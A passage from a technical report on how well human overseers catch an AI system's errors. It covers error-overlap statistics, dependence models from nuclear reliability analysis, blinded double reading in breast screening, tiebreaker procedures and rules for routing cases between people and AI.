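For the blind readings, phi is 0.02 / 0.12, or 0.17. Phi is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two always err together, which is possible only if both have the same error rate. With error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, its maximum is 0.67, so comparing phi between two people of different skill can mislead.

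Phi and excess joint error can also rise when the human check has not weakened. Suppose a training course raised q1 from 82 to 98 per cent and left q0 at 60 per cent. The person would still catch the same 60 errors and would raise far fewer false alarms, but phi would rise from 0.17 to 0.49 because most of her remaining errors would be ones the AI also made. An auditor who wants to know whether people still catch the AI's errors should look at q0 first, and use phi and excess joint error to describe how the errors overlap.

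Agreement and override rates are easier to collect, since they need no reference standard, but they mix up two things. On yes-or-no questions, the agreement rate is

agreement = a·q1 + (1 − a)(1 − q0)

The rate at which people agree with the AI goes up when they accept more right answers, but also when they accept more wrong ones. Suppose two overseers each override the AI on 78 of the same 1,000 cases. One catches 60 errors and wrongly overturns 18 right answers, while the other catches 8 errors and wrongly overturns 70 right answers. The override log would look the same for both. A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether people have changed how often they accept right answers or how often they accept wrong ones.

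### When some cases are hard for everyone

In the blind readings, the person could not see the AI's answers, yet the two shared twice as many errors as chance predicts. Two models from software engineering explain how this happens. Both describe programs that separate teams write to the same specification.

Eckhardt and Lee imagined the pool of all the programs that programmers might write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

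E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs. The first term is what we would expect if failures were unrelated. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, and otherwise it is positive. So two programs from the same pool will fail together more often than chance predicts, even if their authors never spoke.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two pools, such as teams that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The probability of a joint failure is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulty functions, the same formula that Strigini and his co-authors used for mammography. If the inputs that are hard for one pool are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

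Difficulty alone can account for the blind column of the table. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard and 800 are easy. The AI is wrong on 30 per cent of the hard cases and 5 per cent of the easy ones, and the person is wrong on 60 per cent and 10 per cent. This produces the AI's 100 errors and the person's 200. If their errors are unrelated within each group, they will share 40 errors, 36 on the hard cases and 4 on the easy ones. Now suppose a second person finds the cases that are hard for the AI easier than the rest, and is wrong on 10 per cent of them and 22.5 per cent of the others. She also makes 200 errors but shares only 15 with the AI, so her catch rate is 85 per cent. An organisation choosing between these two equally accurate overseers would do better with the second.

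Repeated checks can add little when every inspector finds the same defects hard to see. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) reports an experiment with electronics inspectors in which the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects and the next two each found about 15 per cent more. If the inspections had been independent, the second would have found about 25 per cent more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. The inspectors were experienced and treated the experiment as a challenge, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The remaining defects were probably hard for anyone to see.

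### Separating influence from difficulty

A high phi in a live system could therefore come from hard cases, from the AI's influence on the person, or from both. Comparing blind and assisted judgments on the same cases separates the two causes. Both columns of the table cover the same cases and the same AI answers, so difficulty cannot explain why shared errors rose from 40 to 75. If nothing else differed between the two sets of readings, the tuned screen and training caused the 35 additional shared errors.

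In practice, blind and AI-assisted judgments differ in other ways too. Someone who sees a case twice may remember it, and someone who reads all the blind cases first may be fresher or less practised for them. A common remedy is to split the overseers into two groups. One group judges half the cases blind and the other half with the AI's answers, and the second group does the reverse. If everyone judges the same cases again some weeks later, with the conditions swapped, the study can also compare each person's blind and assisted judgments of the same case.

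People also change their minds without any influence. Of the 60 errors that the person caught blind, she might catch 20 again with the tuned screen and miss 40, while catching 5 new ones, for a net loss of 35. But the screen did not cause all 40 misses. If people who read the cases blind twice miss 10 of their original 60 catches the second time, about 30 of the 40 misses can be attributed to the screen. A small group that reads the cases twice without the AI is enough to estimate how many catches are lost without its influence.

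q0 also depends on which AI answers the raters are compared with. Shi and colleagues scored raters in every condition against one fixed set of answers from a model working alone. This keeps the "AI wrong" cases the same, so a change in q0 can't come from a change in the AI. But raters didn't always see those answers. On two of the datasets, the model working alone could use a search engine, while the assistant on the raters' screens could not. Shi and colleagues present their results as comparisons between conditions, not as proven effects of assistance. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by recording exactly what each person saw and reporting q0 against both the fixed answers and the displayed ones.

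### What influence does to a group

Lost catches do more harm when an organisation relies on several people. In *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied "unique human knowledge", what people know that an AI does not. The nearest equivalent in the two-by-two table is the share of all cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. That share was 6 per cent blind and 2.5 per cent with the tuned screen.

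Fügener and colleagues combined a mathematical model, experiments in which people received an AI's advice, and a simulation based on the experimental data. The advice made each person more accurate on average, but it also made people's choices more alike and reduced their unique knowledge. In the simulation, groups with AI advice performed far worse than groups without it. Crowds usually benefit because people make different mistakes, which cancel out in a vote, but the advice had led people to make the same ones. The researchers found that personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

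The 1,000-case example shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose several people vote on each case, each with the same q0 and q1 as the person in the table, and their errors are independent once we know whether the AI was right. With three voters, the tuned group is right on 91.5 per cent of cases and the blind group on 89.0. With 25 voters, the blind group is right on about 98 per cent and the tuned group on only 90. When the AI is wrong, about 40 per cent of blind voters make the same mistake, so the majority is usually right. In the tuned group about three-quarters make it, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Real people find many of the same cases hard, so a real blind group would gain less. Even so, a test on individuals could favour a screen that makes the group's decisions worse.

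### Testing for knowledge the AI lacks

A person who is less accurate than an AI may still know something useful that it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. Let X be the data available to an algorithm, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the person's prediction. If the person adds nothing to the data, then among cases with the same X, her predictions should be unrelated to the outcomes:

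Y ⫫ Ŷ | X

The test pairs cases that have identical or nearly identical data. It swaps the person's two predictions in each pair with probability one half, and repeats this to produce many shuffled datasets. If the person cannot tell the paired cases apart, swapping should not reduce accuracy on average. If her real predictions are more accurate than almost all the shuffled ones, she must be using information that is not in that data.

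Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decide whether to admit such patients, and the standard Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates their risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. This follow-up let them find many of the errors among the patients doctors had sent home.

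By accuracy alone, the doctors did poorly. They admitted 86 per cent of patients, and only 55 per cent of their decisions were right. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 was right 60 per cent of the time and still caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed admission, against the doctors' 99. (A threshold of 7 raised accuracy to 79 per cent but caught only 73 per cent of those patients.)

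Yet the doctors passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' two decisions made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The swap made no difference in the other pairs, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or the outcomes were the same. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs should have split roughly evenly, with a chance below one in a thousand of a split this lopsided. The doctors may, for example, have learned from talking to patients that some took blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

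The choice of X determines what the test shows. If X is all the raw data, such as the whole mammogram, a radiologist who reads the film better than the software but has no other evidence will fail the test, even though she may catch many of the software's errors. But if X is only the software's answer, she will pass. Alur and colleagues allow for this second version, which is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the person adds anything to a particular AI. It is also easier to run, because no two mammograms are identical and the pairing method works badly on data with many features.

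In a large enough sample, a person can pass the test while catching very few errors. The test also works poorly where a decision changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines this problem among college advisers, who learn about students' interests and struggles in meetings and choose whom to support. If support helps students stay at college, support and staying will be statistically linked even if advisers pick students at random. The link is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers choose well.

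*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) used people's judgments to separate cases that an algorithm could not tell apart. Algorithms often did better than people on average, but human judgment improved predictions on particular cases that could be identified in advance. A single q0 for the whole workload may hide such a group, so an auditor should also calculate q0 for each kind of case.

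### Measuring the person's share of the output

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. They had in mind autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a human involved. The measure uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain an outcome is: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, and a certain outcome has 0. Where the person makes the final decision Z after seeing the automation's answer Y, her responsibility is

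responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the person's decision before we know the automation's answer, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. She scores 0 if she always follows the automation, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its answers. In the 1,000-case example, she scores 0.76 when she works blind and 0.26 with the tuned screen. Douer and Meyer mainly concluded that this share is often low even when people have major functions and the final say, so a rule that requires a human in the loop may achieve little.

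This measure is easier to use because it needs no reference standard, but for the same reason the score doesn't reflect whether the decisions were right. The model contains no random noise, so everything that the automation doesn't determine is attributed to the person. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would score 1. Someone who overrode the AI on a random 22 per cent of cases would score 0.76, the same as the blind reader, but she would catch only 22 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with the blind reader's 60 per cent, and only 72.4 per cent of her decisions would be right.

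The measure can also understate independence. If a person and an AI judge separately and are both always right, they will always agree, and the person will score 0 even though the AI has not influenced them. Because the model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable, a score from this year may not hold after the AI or its cases change. A very low score is still a useful warning that the person rarely changes anything, but q0 should be checked before a high score is treated as good news.

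### How nuclear analysts discount a dependent checker

Some organisations will have to estimate the strength of a check before they have any paired data. Analysts of nuclear accidents have long faced this problem, because they may know how often one person errs at a task but not how often a second person misses the same error. Swain and Guttmann recommend using real data wherever they exist and calculating the second person's error rate separately for cases where the first failed and where the first succeeded, which amounts to measuring q0 and q1. Where no real data exist, they offer a model with five levels of dependence, which moves the checker's error rate part of the way from its independent value, k, towards certain failure.

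Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, restate the five formulas. For a checker who would miss 20 per cent of errors if she were independent, they give:

| Dependence on the first person | Chance of missing an error | If k = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 24% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 31% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 60% |
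| Complete | 1 | 100% |

If the first person makes one error in every 100 tasks, the independent checker lets through 2 errors in every 1,000 tasks and the highly dependent one lets through 6. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume the higher level of dependence when in doubt. They expect more dependence when two tasks are close together in time and place, and when the two people have similar training and status. They assume a second routine checker has a 50 per cent chance of missing an error, and they count no further benefit from a third. They reason that a checker who thinks the work is reliable expects to find nothing wrong and often misses even a plain error.

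The levels are rough judgments. Yang and Park point out that the weights had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades although the handbook itself recommended revising them. They also show how to work backwards from data. If the first party fails w times and both fail m times, the degree of dependence is

d = (m − w·k) / (w·(1 − k))

Their own estimates, from tests of student operators on a reactor simulator, ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each was based on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, too few to replace the old weights yet. A newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expands on existing models by tracing how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

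For the 1,000 cases, the formula gives a dependence of 25 per cent for the blind readings and 69 per cent with the tuned screen, taking the person's unaided error rate of 20 per cent as k. The blind figure is already between moderate and high, only because some cases are hard for both the person and the AI. A designer needs to distinguish this kind of common cause from the direct effect of one task on another, because hiding the AI's answer could remove the 44 points that the tuning added but not the other 25. Removing those would take an overseer with different strengths or different evidence. Swain and Guttmann made the same distinction but did not find it very useful, since a risk analyst needs only the total.

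Analysts can also make mistakes by assuming that people carry out a check as instructed. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt in his own instructions, then watch the meter over the assembler's shoulder. Instead, he asked the assembler for the correct value. The assembler then watched the inspector rather than the meter while turning the wrench, and stopped when the inspector said it was fine. Swain and Guttmann would normally expect such an inspector to catch 90 per cent of wrong settings, but an analyst who assumed that here would have underestimated the chance of a wrong setting by a factor of ten.

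## Choose whether the human judges before or after seeing the AI's answer

The order in which a person and an AI answer determines whether the organisation keeps any record of what the person thought on her own. Designers mostly choose among four orders.

| Order | What she has seen when she first answers | Independent record that survives |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer first | The case and the AI's answer | None |
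| Human first, with a chance to revise | The case only | Her first answer |
| Human first, with an alert only if the AI disagrees | The case only, unless the screen gives other hints | Her first answer, but not her response to the alert |
| Two blind judgments, with a tiebreaker | The case only | Her answer on every case, and the tiebreaker's on disputed cases if he is blind too |

The human's first answer stays on record only if the software saves it before showing the AI's answer and prevents anyone from overwriting it. If the system stores only the revised answer, the log looks the same as if the human had seen the AI's answer from the start.

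### What blinding changed in English breast screening

Much of the evidence on blinding comes from breast screening, where two people often read each mammogram. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data from an earlier trial, CO-OPS, on 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres. For 34 per cent of the women, the software showed the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision. For the rest, the second reader could see the decision. When the two disagreed, a third reader or a group settled the case, a step called arbitration.

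When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, second readers who could see that decision also recalled her 74.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.8 per cent for blind second readers. Seeing the decision therefore reduced disagreement by about a sixth. When the first reader judged the films normal, both blind and unblinded second readers recalled about 2.3 per cent of the women. So seeing a decision to recall influenced second readers, but there was no sign that seeing a normal result did.

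At many centres, two votes for recall are final, so if the second reader copies a mistaken recall, a healthy woman goes for further tests without the third look that a disagreement would have brought. Women were less likely to be recalled when the second reader was blind. The study's abstract gives an overall odds ratio of 0.923, meaning that the odds of recall were about 8 per cent lower, but in the full results this figure applies to 60-year-olds at their first screening (95 per cent credible interval 0.864 to 0.986). At later screenings the ratio was 0.871. With blind second reading, 22.1 per cent of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent without it.

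Blinding may have slightly raised or slightly lowered the number of cancers found (odds ratio 1.029, interval 0.970 to 1.089). The centres were not assigned at random. First readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09 against 5.35 per cent). They may read differently when they know a colleague will see their decision, or the centres that use blinding may differ in other ways. Results were similar at the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are less likely to explain the whole effect.

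The effect of blinding also depends on how disagreements are handled. Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier Dutch comparison, in a programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Blind double reading detected 83 per cent of cancers, compared with 76 per cent for unblinded reading, but also produced more false alarms. With arbitration, as in England, the clearer benefit of blinding was fewer unnecessary recalls.

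Some systems let the second reader choose whether to see the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied one such service in Scotland, with 11 readers and 83,265 sets of mammograms. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. Agreement was not significantly linked to the number of cancers found, but the study left out cancers that were diagnosed between screenings, so it would not have counted tumours that both readers missed. The records also didn't show when a second reader had looked at the first opinion. A system that lets people see the first opinion should log when they do.

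### From a human first reader to an AI

In these studies, both readers were human. The mechanism should also apply when an AI reads first, because seeing an earlier answer can discourage disagreement whatever its source, and a rule that ends the review once the two readers agree works the same way. The size of the effect may differ, because people may trust an AI more or less than a colleague.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how second readers responded to AI and human first readings. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each acted as first reader for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then read the same films with the first reader's marks on the screen. The researchers randomised whether the marks came from the AI or a human, and whether the second reader was told which.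 When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the marks came from the AI, mainly because the second readers rejected more of its false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source, with a correction rate of 19.1 per cent compared with 13.6 per cent when they didn't.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that seeing an AI's answer is harmless. Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show how many more errors a blind reader would have caught. The AI also raised more false alarms than the human first readers, which gave the second readers more to correct and some reason to distrust it. Final decisions were right 80.8 per cent of the time after an AI first reading and 85.0 per cent after a human one. Second readers might challenge a more accurate AI less readily. If one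 AI reads first for a whole screening programme, the same mistaken mark can also influence every second reader, whereas human first readers vary.

### Two blind judgments and a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The paper compares this with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person who makes the final decision.

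The researchers used 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tree rather than running it with live staff. They took answers that people had given without AI help and combined them in every possible pair, with one person as first judge and the other as tiebreaker. The simulated tiebreakers therefore didn't know the earlier answers or that there had been a disagreement, whereas a real tiebreaker would at least know that the case was disputed.

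The tree was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). The tree needed a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, although in the supplementary figures the lowest rate was 20 per cent, for expert colonoscopists.

The tree was usually more accurate than people who got explanations from the AI. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, though three of those 11 came from experiments that showed people an explanation without the AI's answer. It did worse in three, all on hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and a tiebreak was little better than chance.

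Berger and colleagues also report results by whether the AI was right, and these matter more for a safety check. When the AI was right, the tree beat advised people by 10.4 points. When the AI was wrong, the tree did 11.9 points worse than advised people and 17.2 points worse than people with no AI. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time.

The difference comes from how each method handles disagreements. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received the AI's advice kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. So the tree discarded the first person's right answer more often than not, even though she had reached it without any influence from the AI.

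Shared difficulty probably explains much of this, since tiebreakers did far better when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, siding with the AI 71 per cent of the time.

We can apply these averages to the blind judgments in the invented 1,000-case example to see how they affect the catch rate. In that example, the human was right in 740 of the cases the AI got right and 60 of the cases the AI got wrong.

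| | She sees the AI's answer and may revise | A blind tiebreaker settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 900 cases the AI got right | 794 | 854 |
| Right, of the 100 cases the AI got wrong | 48 | 28 |
| Whole-system accuracy | 84.2% | 88.2% |

The tiebreaker adds about 60 right answers but loses 20 catches. This is a bad trade if missing an AI error is more than three times as serious as wrongly overturning a right answer. The final decisions catch only 28 errors, barely more than the 25 the person caught with the tuned screen. But the log of blind judgments still contains all 60 dissents, so the organisation can measure what the tiebreaker discards and change the rule.

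In this example the AI alone would score 90 per cent, better than either arrangement. In Berger and colleagues' own averages, the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, and tiebreakers also chose the right answer in about 21. Always siding with the AI would have scored about the same as using tiebreakers, though this differed between datasets.

### Why people use advice poorly

Berger and colleagues explain their results with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. Here the two things are right and wrong advice. Among cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, the hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice she adopts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice she adopts. Two numbers then describe her behaviour:

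d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)  
c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Discrimination, d′, is zero if she adopts right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart. Response bias, c, is positive if she is reluctant to take advice of any kind and negative if she takes it readily.

On average, people adopted right advice 34 per cent of the time and wrong advice 20 per cent of the time. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at distinguishing right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to change their minds. They kept 80 per cent of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but a good deal of this was stubbornness, since they also kept 66 per cent of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

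The model also shows when a tiebreaker will do better than advice. Let pH be the accuracy of a person working alone and pA the accuracy of the AI. If errors are independent and people never change an answer that matches the AI's, then

accuracy with advice = pH·pA + pH·(1 − pA)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pA·HR  
accuracy of the tree = pH·pA + pH·(1 − pA)·pH + (1 − pH)·pA·pH

The two formulas differ only in how they settle disagreements. Advice relies on the person's ability to judge the AI (HR and FAR), whereas the tree relies on a second person's ability to do the task (pH). For the book reviews in the study, people were 88 per cent accurate alone, so advised people would have needed to be far better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to match the tree. For the hotel reviews, the AI was 87 per cent accurate and people were close to guessing, so advised people could have matched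 or beaten the tree just by following the AI's advice more often.

The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. But its assumption of independent errors overstates the tree's catch rate, because it implies that tiebreakers reject wrong answers as often as they confirm right ones. The figures for advised people are also partly estimates. In four of the 10 datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers inferred how often people changed their minds by comparing the two groups.

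### Rules that keep the dissent

An organisation that wants to catch errors can keep blind judgments and change what happens after a disagreement. The Dutch programme sends every disputed case for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings under this rule. Second readers recalled 612 women whom the first reader had passed. Of these, 82 had cancer and 530 did not. No tiebreaker could dismiss the 82, but there were between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer found. This rule suits tasks where a false alarm does limited harm and a better test exists, but content moderators and raters may have no such test.

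Arbitrators can also overrule the AI when it disagrees with the first reader. In Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI replaced the second reader on old films from 45,602 women at two English centres, with more than three years of follow-up. Pairs of human readers arbitrated and could see both the first reader's and the AI's assessments. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32 per cent of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, compared with 15 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8 per cent with the AI and 5.9 per cent with two human readers.

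The arbiters overruled 93 correct AI recalls, which removed most of the AI's lead. They often had good reason to overrule it. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked only the wrong place. The arbiters also correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 AI false alarms that reached them. Hiding the source of each opinion might make arbitration fairer, but it wouldn't make faint tumours easier to recognise.

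A more skilled tiebreaker should help more. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers in the datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice. When a high performer broke the ties, the tree improved accuracy over AI advice by 17 points for low performers and 5.6 points for high performers. When a low performer broke the ties, every group did between one and about three points worse than with advice. Senior staff are therefore better used on disputed cases than on first readings. These gains are in overall accuracy, though, so an organisation should check separately whether its senior tiebreakers also reject more of the AI's errors.

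### First answers followed by an AI check

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is an established remedy for over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested remedies of this general kind, which they called cognitive forcing. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work as showing that people often deferred to AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface made them stop and think.

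Kraft and colleagues had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. In two conditions, the scorers marked a recording alone and then revised their scoring with the AI's suggestions. In two others, they had the suggestions from the start. The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a scorer misses real arousals or marks false ones.

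The result of the later check depended on the reference standard. The scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 against the kind of labels used to train the AI, but stayed at 0.57 against a consensus of unaided scorers. With the AI's help, the scorers found more of the consensus events (84 per cent, up from 69), but a smaller share of their marks were correct (44 per cent, down from 51). They had added many of the AI's suggestions, right and wrong, and rarely deleted their own marks. A designer who used only the first standard would have reported a large improvement, when the scorers may just have started marking events more like the AI.

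The consensus standard is itself biased, because each scorer's unaided marks helped to form it. The scorers also agreed with one another barely more often than chance, and the comparison covers only two recordings. The study provides little evidence about timing, because each condition used a different patient's recording. But one scorer's behaviour shows a benefit of judging before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's suggestions were available from the start, this scorer checked only those and skipped the rest of the recording, and so could not find any event the AI had missed. In the conditions with a later check, the same person had to score the whole recording first.

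### What readers saw in Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM, a study within Germany's breast screening programme, is the largest real-world example of an alert that appears after the radiologist's first reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and at least one of them used the AI software for 260,739 women. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

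The software helped radiologists both before and after they judged the films. It tagged 59 per cent of the examinations in the AI group as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in the worklist before opening the films. For the 1.5 per cent it classified as highly suspicious, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged the films unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

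In PRAIM, the radiologist saw the AI's answer first on examinations tagged normal and gave her own answer first on the others. She was not completely blind in the second group, since a missing tag meant that the AI had not cleared the case. But this was only a weak hint, because the AI rated fewer than 4 per cent of the untagged examinations highly suspicious.

The software judged 3,959 examinations highly suspicious and showed an alert for the 2,233 that a radiologist had passed as normal. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

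Much less is known about how well the radiologists caught cancers that the AI had tagged as normal. They found 20 in the AI group, but nobody yet knows how many they missed. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the rest. Some of that difference is sensible because tagged films are usually easier, but spending less time also makes radiologists less likely to notice a cancer the AI missed. Eisemann and colleagues themselves suggest that the tag may reduce false alarms through automation bias.

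Radiologists also chose when to use the software, unlike in Sweden's MASAI trial, which assigned women at random. Some opened the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this. Several of them worked for the company that makes the software. The most useful data for an auditor may be from the 152,970 women for whom only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The software did not show its results to the other radiologist, so that radiologist's reading could serve as a comparison if the auditor accounts for how radiologists chose their viewer.

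### The cost in time and staff

Keeping a first answer takes the least extra work when the same person gives it and then revises it. Even so, sleep scoring took longer when the AI check came later than when the AI helped from the start, and most of the scorers preferred help from the start. This order also leaves the final decision to someone who has already committed to an answer. In Berger and colleagues' data, people took only a third of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer. Sticking to one's first answer protects the catch rate but lowers accuracy, so a designer who wants accuracy should have someone else settle the disagreement.

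In those datasets, a tiebreaker adds 0.2 to 0.5 human judgments per case. Whether this raises the total workload depends on what the AI replaces. In Warren and colleagues' study, replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 22 per cent at the first centre and 142 per cent at the second. The second centre had previously arbitrated only disagreements, while the first had also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall. Even if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by 44 per cent at the first centre and 36 per cent at the second. The AI could not process about 9 per cent of the films, which would still need two human readers.

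Extra reviews can be quick when the AI comes in after the human readings. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI acting as an additional reader flagged 1,345 cases for another human look. Reviewers handled about 90 per cent of them at least as fast as a routine mammogram. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases, including 10 of the 11 cancers, so the extra work from a late check may depend mostly on how many cases the AI flags.

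## Choose what the screen shows and which cases reach the human

Designers also decide what the overseer sees and which cases reach her. Her screen may show the AI's recommended answer, a confidence score, an explanation, or a short list of answers she must choose from. A routing rule may send her some cases and leave the rest to the AI. These choices affect the whole system's accuracy and determine which of the AI's errors she has a chance to catch.

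### Leaving confident cases to the AI

The clearest example of designing for accuracy comes from three economists. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to find the most accurate combination of routing rule and display, and tested it on fact-checking. (The figures below come from their version of August 2026.)

Their method depends on a single curve, V(x). Suppose an AI estimates that a statement is true with probability x. The estimate is calibrated, which means that about 70 per cent of the statements it puts at 0.7 really are true. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees this estimate classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decided alone, it would answer "true" whenever x was above 0.5. For each x, the designer compares two chances of a right answer:

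person decides after seeing x: V(x)  
AI decides alone: max(x, 1 − x)

A person can match the AI's accuracy by copying its answers, so a rational person should never do worse. In cases where people do worse anyway, leaving the decision to the AI raises accuracy.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or the cases behind it. If so, researchers can measure the curve of accuracy against displayed probability once and use it to predict the results of untried policies. The curve's shape also shows how much detail to display. If it is convex, meaning it sags in the middle, replacing exact estimates with averages can only lower accuracy, so people should see the exact figure.

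In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia. They saw an estimate from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. They were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73.3 per cent, but the gap between them varied greatly from case to case. When the AI's estimate was 0.5, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying it.

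In the second stage, 2,000 new participants worked under five policies based on this curve.

| Policy | Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | AI decides below 0.33 and above 0.69; people decide the rest and see the estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | AI decides below about 0.40 and above about 0.67; people decide the rest and see only their average, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
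| Stoplight | People decide everything and see one of three averaged estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Full disclosure, no automation | People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% (first-stage result) | 72.3% |
| No disclosure, no automation | People decide everything and know only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did contribute. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimates on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is nearly flat across those cases, so people were right about as often whether the estimate was 0.45 or 0.6. When people had to decide every case, showing them the estimates added about 3.5 points, and three rough levels worked as well as exact figures.

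Agarwal and his colleagues also calculated what to show if the goal were to make people follow the AI. That display has only two signals, one for estimates up to about 0.52 and one for higher estimates, so it amounts to a bare recommendation. It produces agreement partly by hiding how unsure the AI is, which an overseer looking for errors needs to know.

### The errors nobody examines

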